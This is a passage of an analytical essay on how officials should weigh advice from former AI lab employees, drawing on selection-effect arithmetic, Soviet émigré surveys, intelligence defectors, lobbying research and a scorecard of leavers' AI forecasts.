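The probabilities for real labs are unknown. Zeki records people's jobs but not their opinions, and neither government publishes a list of the leavers it consults. Estimating how likely a worried employee is to become an adviser requires knowing how many employees are worried, which is what the official was trying to find out. Researchers who surveyed émigrés from closed countries could at least compare them with a census, but an official can only try several guesses. The next table starts from a panel of ten worried advisers and two others.

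| How many times likelier a worried employee is to become an adviser | Share of all staff who are worried |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 (the invented lab) | 20% |
| 40 | 11% |

The same panel could come from a lab where almost everyone is worried or from one where hardly anyone is. There is a little evidence on the first step. OpenAI's safety staff left about three times as fast as other employees in 2024, close to the invented figure of 2.5, but that was an unusually bad year, and being on a safety team is not quite the same as being worried. There seems to be no data on the second step.

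### Twelve advisers from one circle

Selection shifts the average opinion on a panel. The advisers may also all be wrong in the same way, because they worked on the same teams and still talk to each other. For instance, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a joint letter in August 2024 criticising OpenAI's stance on a Californian AI bill. An official who met them separately that month would have heard much the same opinion from both.

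Statisticians measure this with an effective number of independent opinions. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, where 0 means that their mistakes have nothing to do with each other and 1 means that they make exactly the same ones. Then *n* advisers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With twelve advisers and *r* at 0.5, this is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more people from the same circle hardly helps, because the number can never pass 1/r, which is 2. A minister who hired a hundred of them would still have fewer than two independent opinions.

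Choosing advisers from different circles helps a great deal. If six came from one circle and six from another, and the circles had nothing in common, the same twelve people would count as about 3.4 independent opinions. Three from each of four such circles would count as six. Real labs are less separate than this, since researchers keep moving between them, and half of the people Goldman named left one lab for the same rival. Someone from Anthropic and someone from OpenAI may well have sat in the same meetings in 2023.

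The value of 0.5 for *r* is a guess. At 0.2, the twelve advisers would be equivalent to nearly four independent ones. Only shared mistakes count toward *r*, so if twelve people agree because each saw the same failed safety test, their agreement is not a sign that anything is wrong.

### What current staff think

The obvious remedy is to ask the people who stayed how worried they are. Nobody seems to have published a proper survey of current frontier lab staff, but there are several partial substitutes.

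AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, is running an anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. It has promised a report but has posted no results on the survey's page. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and which channels they use. Officials would learn from the answers how well speaking up works inside labs, but not necessarily how many employees share the advisers' fears. Respondents are volunteers too, and AIWI has to check that they work at a lab without learning who they are, partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

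The largest public expression of staff opinion is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that more than 1,100 employees signed in July 2026. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the petition does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

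The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 (47%) came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Even if all of them had been researchers, they would make up only about 5% of the 20,900 people Zeki tracks.

The 5% who signed are not a measure of how many employees are worried. Many people never saw the letter, disliked its wording, or don't sign things. Conversely, signing carried little risk for Anthropic employees, because their chief executive had signed too. Yet 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, asked to stay anonymous, so some people evidently still saw a risk. The letter does show that when a former employee tells an official that AI might outrun human control, more than a thousand people still inside the companies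 have backed roughly the same claim.

After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both work on safety, and Marks was giving his impression, not a count. But if he is right, worry is more common among the people with the widest view of the company, and a government that hires senior leavers would get a panel whose views are closer to those of the company's senior staff than to those of its staff as a whole.

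Surveys of AI researchers in general suggest less worry, though the results depend heavily on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most, with similar results in universities and industry. More of them mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Both findings can be true, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud. Measuring the 20% in the invented lab would require a definition of "worried".

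One older attempt collected staff views directly for a government. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government. The report's researchers heard significant safety concerns from workers at leading labs. Workers who agreed to talk may also be more worried than average, but people who still had their jobs were saying much the same things as people who had quit.

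### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this choice. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman feared that easy exit would weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though loyalty can delay them. The possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since managers listen to people they are afraid of losing.

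AI researchers have a lot of influence over their employers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, and the company backed an auditing bill in California at the last minute. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. If the staff are right, a researcher who stays may do more for a particular law than one who leaves to lobby for it.

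Speaking up from inside a lab has limits, though. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, and a DeepMind group in London launched a bid for union recognition, but the deal stands. Turner left, while Andreas Kirsch, who had called the contract's safeguards "meaningless weasel words", was still at Google in late July and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Coxon also signed it, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. He spoke up before leaving, as one would expect from someone who had not made up his mind in advance.

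Hirschman also observed that when American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in their posts, their colleagues came to treat them as the house critics. Their objections were predictable, so colleagues could listen politely and ignore them. Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI is very similar. According to Huxiu, he remembered leaders who listened carefully, agreed with what people told them and then did nothing.

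When a ministry hires a critic from a lab, the lab has one fewer critic on its staff. In the invented lab, departures reduced the share of staff who were worried from 20% to 17%. If the same departure rates applied every year for five years and the lab hired nobody, the share would fall to about 9%. UK AISI might gain a good adviser but make the lab it studies a little more complacent.

Hiring can easily outweigh the effect of departures on the opinions of a lab's staff. Anthropic hires 22 researchers and engineers for each one who leaves and has been more than doubling in size each year, so its staff's opinions depend far more on whom it recruits than on whom it loses. DeepMind hires two for each one who leaves, so departures matter much more there.

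### Being unrepresentative and being right

Former employees who reach governments can be unrepresentative of their colleagues and still be right. The selection effect can ruin an official's estimate of how many people at OpenAI think the company cuts corners. It matters much less when the official wants to know whether the company does cut corners, because one engineer who remembers a particular release well may be enough to answer that. Reweighting leavers' views can't show whether their warnings have tended to come true, which has to be checked against the record of their forecasts.

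People may also leave because of what they saw at work. In the invented lab, employees arrive with a fixed level of worry. But the former employees in New York Magazine's interviews had mostly known about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them. In Huxiu's reading, their trust in the companies is what changed. David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases, left in 2026 complaining that he and his colleagues ran from one launch to the next with little time to consider deeper changes. His experience of those twelve launches is substantial evidence about that problem, and dismissing his view because he resigned would discard the evidence that led him to resign.

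Other people watched the same launches and stayed. They may have drawn a different conclusion, or drawn the same one and decided that leaving would make things worse. Hubinger and Marks were in the second group. They agreed with Coxon about the danger and about the lack of a reliable method for controlling very advanced AI, but kept working there. An official can therefore probably rely on a leaver's description of a problem when somebody still inside confirms it, but should be more careful with the leaver's view of what to do about it.

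The selection effect would also be less misleading if worry were widespread. If 60% of staff were worried instead of 20%, the same leaving and advising rates would produce a panel in which 97% of members were worried. The official would still underestimate how many staff were not worried, but would be right that most were.

Finally, current staff are also a selected group, so agreement with them is an odd test of accuracy. Companies choose whom to hire, and Anthropic in particular attracts people who already accept its case for building dangerous technology to make it safer. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what counts as reasonable inside a company, so it was "not surprising" that each company concluded it ought to win the race. He had left by then and had his own reasons to think so, but his explanation is plausible.

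Shares also give employees a reason to stay. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there wait six months for their first shares to vest, or become theirs to keep. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company had tied departing employees' vested shares to a promise not to criticise it. He refused to sign and kept his shares in the end, but others had to decide without knowing whether they would keep theirs. Such a condition affects who speaks as well as who leaves, because anyone who signed would be a much less useful adviser.

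Some motives for staying are harder to measure. Coxon thought that staying in a lab was a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained. Others had compared leaving to giving up a nationality.

Unvested shares probably make today's leavers less typical of lab staff, because people who give up a fortune tend to have strong views or to be rich already. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their staff can sell, many who stayed for the money will be free to go, and some might take a government salary for a few years. Those leavers would probably be more typical.

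## How other fields have tested the reports of people who left

For most of the Cold War, Western scholars could not run surveys in the Soviet Union, and most of the people free to describe it had left, often because they hated it. This was a harder version of the problem officials face with former lab employees. Two large American projects interviewed people who had left anyway. Intelligence services have long relied on defectors, and lobbying firms in Washington pay former congressional staff for their knowledge and contacts. The experience of these scholars, services and firms gives some evidence about when to trust former insiders.

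### Refugees from Stalin's Soviet Union

In 1950 and 1951 the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System interviewed Soviet citizens who had ended up in West Germany, Austria and the United States after the Second World War. The US Air Force paid more than $900,000 for the study to learn its new rival's strengths and weaknesses. Brandenberger (2020), in *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System Online*, counts 707 interviews with 331 people. About half covered a person's whole life, and the rest a special subject such as economics or partisan warfare. Almost 3,000 refugees also filled in a long questionnaire.

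The interviewees had unusually strong reasons to dislike the Soviet system, yet many still held socialist views on economic and social questions, and only a small minority rejected everything Soviet. Nearly three-quarters had avoided being sent home after the war, and the rest had fled later. About 80% had been arrested or had a relative who had been. Only 6% admitted to having belonged to the Communist Party.

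The Harvard team gave each refugee four separate interviews to allow for personal opinions and prejudices, The Harvard Crimson (1951) reported. Interviewers tried to keep the total to 12 hours over three days and recorded no names, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953). The team preferred people who had left most recently, as Kluckhohn and Bahry (1990) note in *Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, 1950-1951*. One of its reports, listed in Lex Books' *Project on the Soviet Social System*, compared people displaced by the war with people who defected afterwards. If both groups describe a factory in the same way, a grudge is unlikely to explain the defectors' description.

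Anonymity probably made people more candid, but hardly anyone can now check an individual's story. The interviewers also made no recordings. They took notes and dictated a version in English, and the Russian word for famine sometimes became "hunger" in the transcript. A ministry's record of a talk with a former lab employee could contain similar errors, for example if an official writes that a model was finished when the adviser said only that its pretraining was.

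Jencks's *Study Finds Russian Revolt Improbable in Near Future* reports that the study concluded Russians generally detested the regime but were unlikely to revolt. Refugees' testimony can't support the first claim. Joseph Berliner, an economist who had worked on the project, later pointed out that the share of refugees who accepted the regime's values couldn't be used to estimate the share of the population that did. The second claim is more convincing, because people who hated the regime had reason to hope for a revolt, and their testimony still didn't suggest that one was likely.

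Soviet authorities released much more data in the mid-1950s and let foreigners visit. The project's results held up well against this new evidence, according to Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, a collection of early findings from the second project.

### The last normal period

James Millar, an economist at the University of Illinois, ran that second study, the Soviet Interview Project. By the early 1980s tens of thousands of Soviet emigrants, most of them Jewish, had settled in the United States. His team used resettlement agencies' records to list 33,618 eligible adults and drew a random sample, weighted to include more people from unusual backgrounds. The team interviewed 2,793 people, 79% of those it tried to reach, and did most of the interviews in 1983.

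Applying to leave the Soviet Union usually changed a person's life, so an emigrant's last months there were a poor guide to ordinary conditions. The team therefore asked each person when they had applied and whether their plans to leave had disrupted their life before that. It defined the "last normal period" as the five years before the application or the disruption, whichever came first. Interviewers marked this period on a chart in front of the respondent and pointed to it whenever a question was about those years. On average, the period had ended 53 months before the interview (Anderson and Silver 1986, *The SIP General Survey Sample*).

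Hostility was less of a problem than outsiders expected. Asked why they had left, 48% of the emigrants mentioned family or friends, 46% religion or ethnicity, 43% politics and 27% money (people could give several reasons). Fewer than 2% had taken part in a protest or a job action. The researchers could also use the remaining bias to set an upper limit. Fewer than 30% of the emigrants had read banned underground literature in their last normal period, and the share in the wider population was probably lower still, because people who chose to leave were presumably more likely to have read it than people who stayed.

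To find out whether being Jewish affected the answers, the team included every known non-Jew on its list. It also compared the answers of husbands and wives, most of whom it had interviewed separately. *The Validity of Survey Responses*, by Anderson and Silver, makes this comparison for 163 couples who had shared a home in the Soviet Union. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, ran separate surveys of emigrants and of Soviet travellers visiting the West, and Parta's *Data Validation* (2007) compares the two groups.

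| What emigrants reported | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urban housing space per person | Soviet statistics, 1978 | 13.5 square metres against 12.9 |
| Hours worked a week | Soviet statistics | 40.0 against 40.6 |
| Share of people with jobs | Soviet statistics, 1979 | 69.5% against 71.0% |
| Household income and wealth | Their spouses' answers | Very close agreement |
| Whether farming or medical care should be private | Answers of people with weaker or no Jewish identity | Little or no difference |
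| Ethnic discrimination in education and jobs | Answers of people with weaker or no Jewish identity | Clear differences |
| Listening to Western radio | Travellers' answers | Twice the rate, but the same ranking of stations |

The emigrants were most reliable on concrete facts about their own lives. Couples can share a mistake, so the match with Soviet statistics is better evidence than agreement between spouses. Anderson and Silver found much less agreement where a question was ambiguous or the behaviour had varied over time. A former lab employee's answer about whether the company "usually" finished its safety tests before a launch may be unreliable for the same reasons.

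The radio results show how a biased group can still be informative. An official who relied on emigrants would have estimated the audience at twice its real size but correctly identified the most popular station. Millar's team similarly warned against reading its percentages as estimates for the Soviet population. It used the data mainly to study relationships between variables, such as whether education raised women's pay as much as men's.

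Opinions about the system as a whole sometimes became outdated. In 1950 the young and well educated were the Soviet regime's strongest supporters among the refugees, but among the emigrants of the 1980s they were its harshest critics. The refugees and emigrants differed in other ways, but Millar thought support for the regime really had changed. If he was right, a scholar who relied on the Harvard findings in 1980 would have misjudged who was loyal, even though the original work was careful.

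### Defectors and Curveball

Intelligence services treat much of what a defector knows as perishable because the other side soon learns who has left and can change its codes, recall its agents and abandon its meeting places within days. An AI company has less reason to react like this. It will cancel a departing researcher's passwords, but it won't replace a good training method just because one more outsider knows it. A researcher's knowledge of methods therefore goes out of date only as fast as the company's research advances.

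Records help because they last longer than memories and other people can examine them. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, took more than a hundred documents with him when he defected in September 1945. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who retired in 1984, reached Britain in 1992 with notes he had copied from secret files. The notes were at least eight years old by then, but they identified Melita Norwood, who had passed British atomic secrets to Moscow decades earlier. Their age hardly affected their value as evidence of what the KGB had done, though it made them useless for learning what the KGB planned next.

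"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but did not let the Americans question him properly. The agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his account between January 2000 and September 2001. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used his story at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following month.

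The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) got to interview al-Janabi only in March 2004, and soon concluded that he had made the story up. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that he had lost his job in 1995, at about the time he claimed to have started work on the trucks. Travel records also showed that he was abroad when a fatal accident he described supposedly happened in 1998. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied.

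The dates were the easiest thing to check in this case. An engineer can invent a technically plausible account of a truck, but will find it much harder to invent a job history that matches someone else's records. The volume of reporting was also misleading, because a hundred reports from one man still count as one source. One of the other sources that seemed to support him had already been the subject of a fabrication warning in May 2002.

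The refugees Harvard interviewed also hoped to stay in the West, but their transcripts carried no names, so a dramatic answer could not help anyone's visa application. Al-Janabi's story was tied to his asylum claim, and he became more valuable as it became more alarming. Officials should therefore look more closely at what an adviser gains from a particular answer than at whether the adviser dislikes the old employer.

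Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, was a much better source. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes before fleeing to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq's government, apparently worried about what he would reveal, then handed UN inspectors a large cache of documents stored on a chicken farm. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, which suggests that he was largely right. His listeners had expected the opposite, which was a reason to take him more seriously than they did.

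### Lobbyists who lose their senator

The best measurement of what a leaver's contacts are worth comes from lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, tracks the revenue from 1998 to 2008 of former congressional staff who had become lobbyists in Washington, using the clients and fees that American lobbyists have to disclose. It compares changes in revenue for lobbyists whose former boss left Congress with changes for those whose former boss was still there.

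Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists still knew just as much about how the Senate worked, so the 24% is a fair measure of what clients had been paying for access to one person. Clients paid the other 76% for everything else, including other contacts, skill and knowledge of procedure.

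The same method helps to separate a leaver's contacts from their expertise, which is a different question from whether officials favour their former employers. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tried to do this for lobbyists in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They found that lobbyists followed politicians they knew when those politicians moved to committees on other subjects, which suggests that clients were buying the relationship. Some experts, though, got a hearing from politicians of both parties. Lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise, whereas a government that hires a former lab employee mostly wants expertise.

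Josh McCrain (2018) studied connections beyond the former boss in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*. He found that former staff with more connections to people still working in Congress earned more as lobbyists. This suggests that connections can lose value gradually as well as suddenly, because the network shrinks each time someone in it leaves Congress.

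How long such contacts last depends on turnover. About a tenth of US Senate seats change hands every two years, so it would take about 13 years for half of today's senators to leave. If a former OpenAI employee's old colleagues leave at the 21% a year estimated earlier for the company's research and engineering staff, half will be gone in about three years. At Anthropic's rate of 7%, that would take nearly ten years. Colleagues who move to other labs can no longer report what is happening at the old one.

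### Questioning a former lab employee

The idea of a last normal period applies well to AI companies. Alex Turner argued for months inside DeepMind against its Pentagon deal before he resigned, so his final weeks may be a poor guide to how managers usually treated safety staff. An official should ask him about the time before the dispute as well. Jacob Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and may not have had a normal period there, though he could probably describe one at OpenAI.

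For every claim, officials need to know the date of the information and whether the person saw it firsthand or heard about it. The Soviet emigrants lost most of their access when they left, but former lab staff keep talking to friends at the labs, so one sentence can combine something they saw in 2024 with gossip from last week. Officials can separate the two by asking, "When did you last see this yourself?"

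Interviewers should ask about events before asking what they mean. Millar's team did something similar with drinking. It expected its mostly Jewish sample to be untypical, so it asked emigrants what effects they had seen alcohol have at work instead of how much they drank. An official could ask David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on twelve OpenAI model releases, how many days passed between the last safety test and each launch, and whether a test result ever moved the date. His answers would make it easier to judge his view that the company worked too fast, and other people who worked on the same launches could confirm or correct the details.

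Knowing the direction of a bias can also set a limit, as it did with the banned literature. If several people who resigned in protest can each remember only one launch in which managers overruled a safety objection, such cases were probably rare in the parts of the company they could see. If people who left for better pay remember five, the official should be more worried. This reasoning works only for things the former employees were well placed to notice.

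Former staff who advise governments may mostly share one motive for leaving, so comparing leavers with different motives takes some effort. Anderson and Silver had a lopsided list, so they selected every member of the smallest group. A ministry could similarly seek out former staff who left for money, family or a start-up and have never written about AI risk.

Officials should also ask a former employee what kind of record would confirm or refute their claim. They should not ask the person to bring it, because that could break a confidentiality agreement or lead to a trade-secret suit. A government testing office that has an agreement with the company can request the record instead. Even a refusal would be informative, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse.

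The small number of former lab employees is the biggest obstacle to copying the émigré surveys. Millar's team could choose from more than 33,000 people. By Kokotajlo's count, only 14 safety staff left OpenAI during its best-known exodus, too few to split into two groups and compare statistically. Anonymity is also harder to protect in such a small group. The Soviet projects could promise it because thousands of emigrants had lived in similar flats and worked in similar factories, but a former employee who describes one meeting about one model may be identifiable to everyone else who was there.

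Former lab staff also know each other. Anderson and Silver found that couples who could have discussed the survey before both had answered agreed no more closely than other couples. That is reassuring for questions about square metres of housing, but less so for why a company overruled its safety team, which former colleagues may have discussed for two years until they settled on one version. Interviewing them separately won't undo that, so an official would do better to find someone who was present for the decision but isn't part of their circle.

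The pace of change matters even more. The emigrants' 53-month delay did little harm to their accounts of housing or working hours. After the same delay, at the half-lives assumed earlier, about 5% of a former lab employee's knowledge of training methods would still be true, and about 13% of their knowledge of how the company made decisions. Time horizons would have grown almost 300-fold even at the slower rate of 2019 to 2025. A survey like Millar's, which took more than four years from first planning meeting to last interview, would describe the AI industry as it used to be by the time it came out.

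One advantage of this speed is that it exposes false reports sooner. Scholars waited several years for Soviet figures that could confirm or contradict the Harvard refugees' accounts. If a former employee describes an unreleased model to officials in March and the company releases it in May, government testers can check the description within weeks.

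## Former employees' forecasts and warnings, checked against events

Some former lab employees have published claims with dates attached, which anyone can now check. Three of the best-known cases come from people who left OpenAI in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay two months after leaving, William Saunders testified to the US Senate after seven months, and Daniel Kokotajlo led the *AI 2027* scenario, which appeared after twelve. Most of their forecasts about the pace of AI progress up to now can be scored. Outsiders can check only part of what Saunders and Aschenbrenner said about conduct inside OpenAI, and the catastrophes that all three warned about have not had time to happen.

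### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), published that June, he measured AI progress in factors of ten. Companies were roughly tripling the computing power behind their largest models each year, and better algorithms provided a further gain of about the same size, so "effective compute" grew roughly tenfold a year. He extrapolated these trends and concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

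Aschenbrenner's forecasts of revenue and investment have held up best. Mainstream analysts expected Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, to have revenue of perhaps $120–130 billion in 2025. Aschenbrenner expected more than $200 billion, and Nvidia passed that figure in its financial year ending in January 2026. He also forecast worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, according to figures Fortune published in October, though some of that spending is unrelated to AI.

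Aschenbrenner was too early on revenue. He expected a big technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that rate in July, but only when added together, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most of the miss came from rounding up his projection. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a year in February 2024, and doubling that every six months, as he did, gives $64 billion in August 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that September, almost exactly on the trend projected for OpenAI.

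*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay as of mid-2026 and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The grader runs a website that tracks these predictions and relied heavily on an AI model for the research, so the tally is only a rough guide. One of the "on track" grades also depends on the edition. In the PDF, Aschenbrenner predicts that machines will outpace "college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, while his web version has "many college graduates", which is easier to satisfy.

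The grader marked wrong the prediction that open models would fade because the leading labs' secrets would give those labs a lasting advantage. Open models were only three to six months behind. A commenter objected that this was still a large gap, and the grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge. The error matters because much of the essay's advice to government, such as guarding the labs' algorithms like military secrets, assumed that those secrets would last.

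Aschenbrenner wrote that everything in the essay came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". If so, its forecasts test his judgement more than what he learned at OpenAI. He may still have drawn on his old job when he wrote that labs were already developing the methods that would follow ordinary language models, and put reinforcement learning first on his list. OpenAI already had an early version of o1, which relied on reinforcement learning, and announced the model three months later. But rumours of that work had reached the press, so an attentive outsider could have written the same passage.

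His forecast for AI researchers runs to the end of 2027. METR's finding about the pace at Anthropic makes the forecast look more likely to come true than it did in the summer, although models still failed at designing evaluations, which is a normal part of a researcher's job.

### Saunders and the gold medal

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told senators that OpenAI's new system had leapt from failing to qualify for the International Olympiad in Informatics to winning a gold medal. He had spent years at school training for that contest.

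Saunders told the Senate that an OpenAI model had already reached gold-medal level, which was wrong under the contest's rules. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that a version of o1 built for the contest scored 213 points out of 600 with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. A gold medal took about 360 points, and the model reached 362 only when the researchers allowed 10,000 submissions. The official score put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). OpenAI reached gold level within the rules in August 2025, eleven months after Saunders's testimony.

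Saunders seems to have used the more favorable of two published results, and he could no longer simply ask a colleague what the score meant. Still, a senator who concluded only that AI would soon beat the best school-age programmers would have been right.

His written statement said that AGI was plausible "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. When the chairman asked him about timing, he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, but added that it would probably take longer (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Someone who read only the written statement could easily have mistaken this early date for his best guess.

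### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, listed "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed their scenario, alongside trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote his best-known earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year before OpenAI hired him, and it was mostly accurate about the next four years. That success may simply reflect his skill at forecasting.

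The scenario follows a fictional leading company month by month, which makes it easy to check against events. The 2025 results in the table come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, and the 2026 revenue figure comes from Todd.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
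| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

For each of the scenario's 2025 predictions, the self-assessment expressed the actual pace of events as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI took six months, so on this measure events moved at a third of the predicted pace. Across all categories the pace was about 65%. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75% and their median is 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the 65% figure keeps that subject from dominating. In October Todd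 put the overall pace at 70–90%.

The scenario has AI go from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing those months by 0.65 to reflect the 65% pace moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They also found an error in their published graph. AI's time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the speed of the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the speed of a central run of their 2025 model. Because readers had misunderstood the title, they added a note in November 2025 to explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.

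Kokotajlo's forecast moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In early 2026 his median date for a fully automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

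On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They read METR's report on Anthropic as showing that AI was speeding up AI progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given that less than a 4% chance.

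The evidence that changed their minds came from inside a lab, but they got it through METR's access. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI 31 months earlier. His experience there presumably helped him interpret the report, but it hadn't led him to expect the result.

### What outsiders and current staff expected

Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

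| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
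| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high"? | 30% likely | Yes |

Most of these forecasters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so as a group their outlook was closer to Kokotajlo's than most officials' is. That half did no better on the questions than those who expected such machines later.

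Broader panels did worse. Todd took part in LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

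AI researchers outside the panel also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

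Another outsider, the forecasting company FutureSearch, studied the *AI 2027* models with their authors in Berkeley before publication. It expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch (2026) wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Kokotajlo had moved towards the company's more cautious view during 2025, then away from it again.

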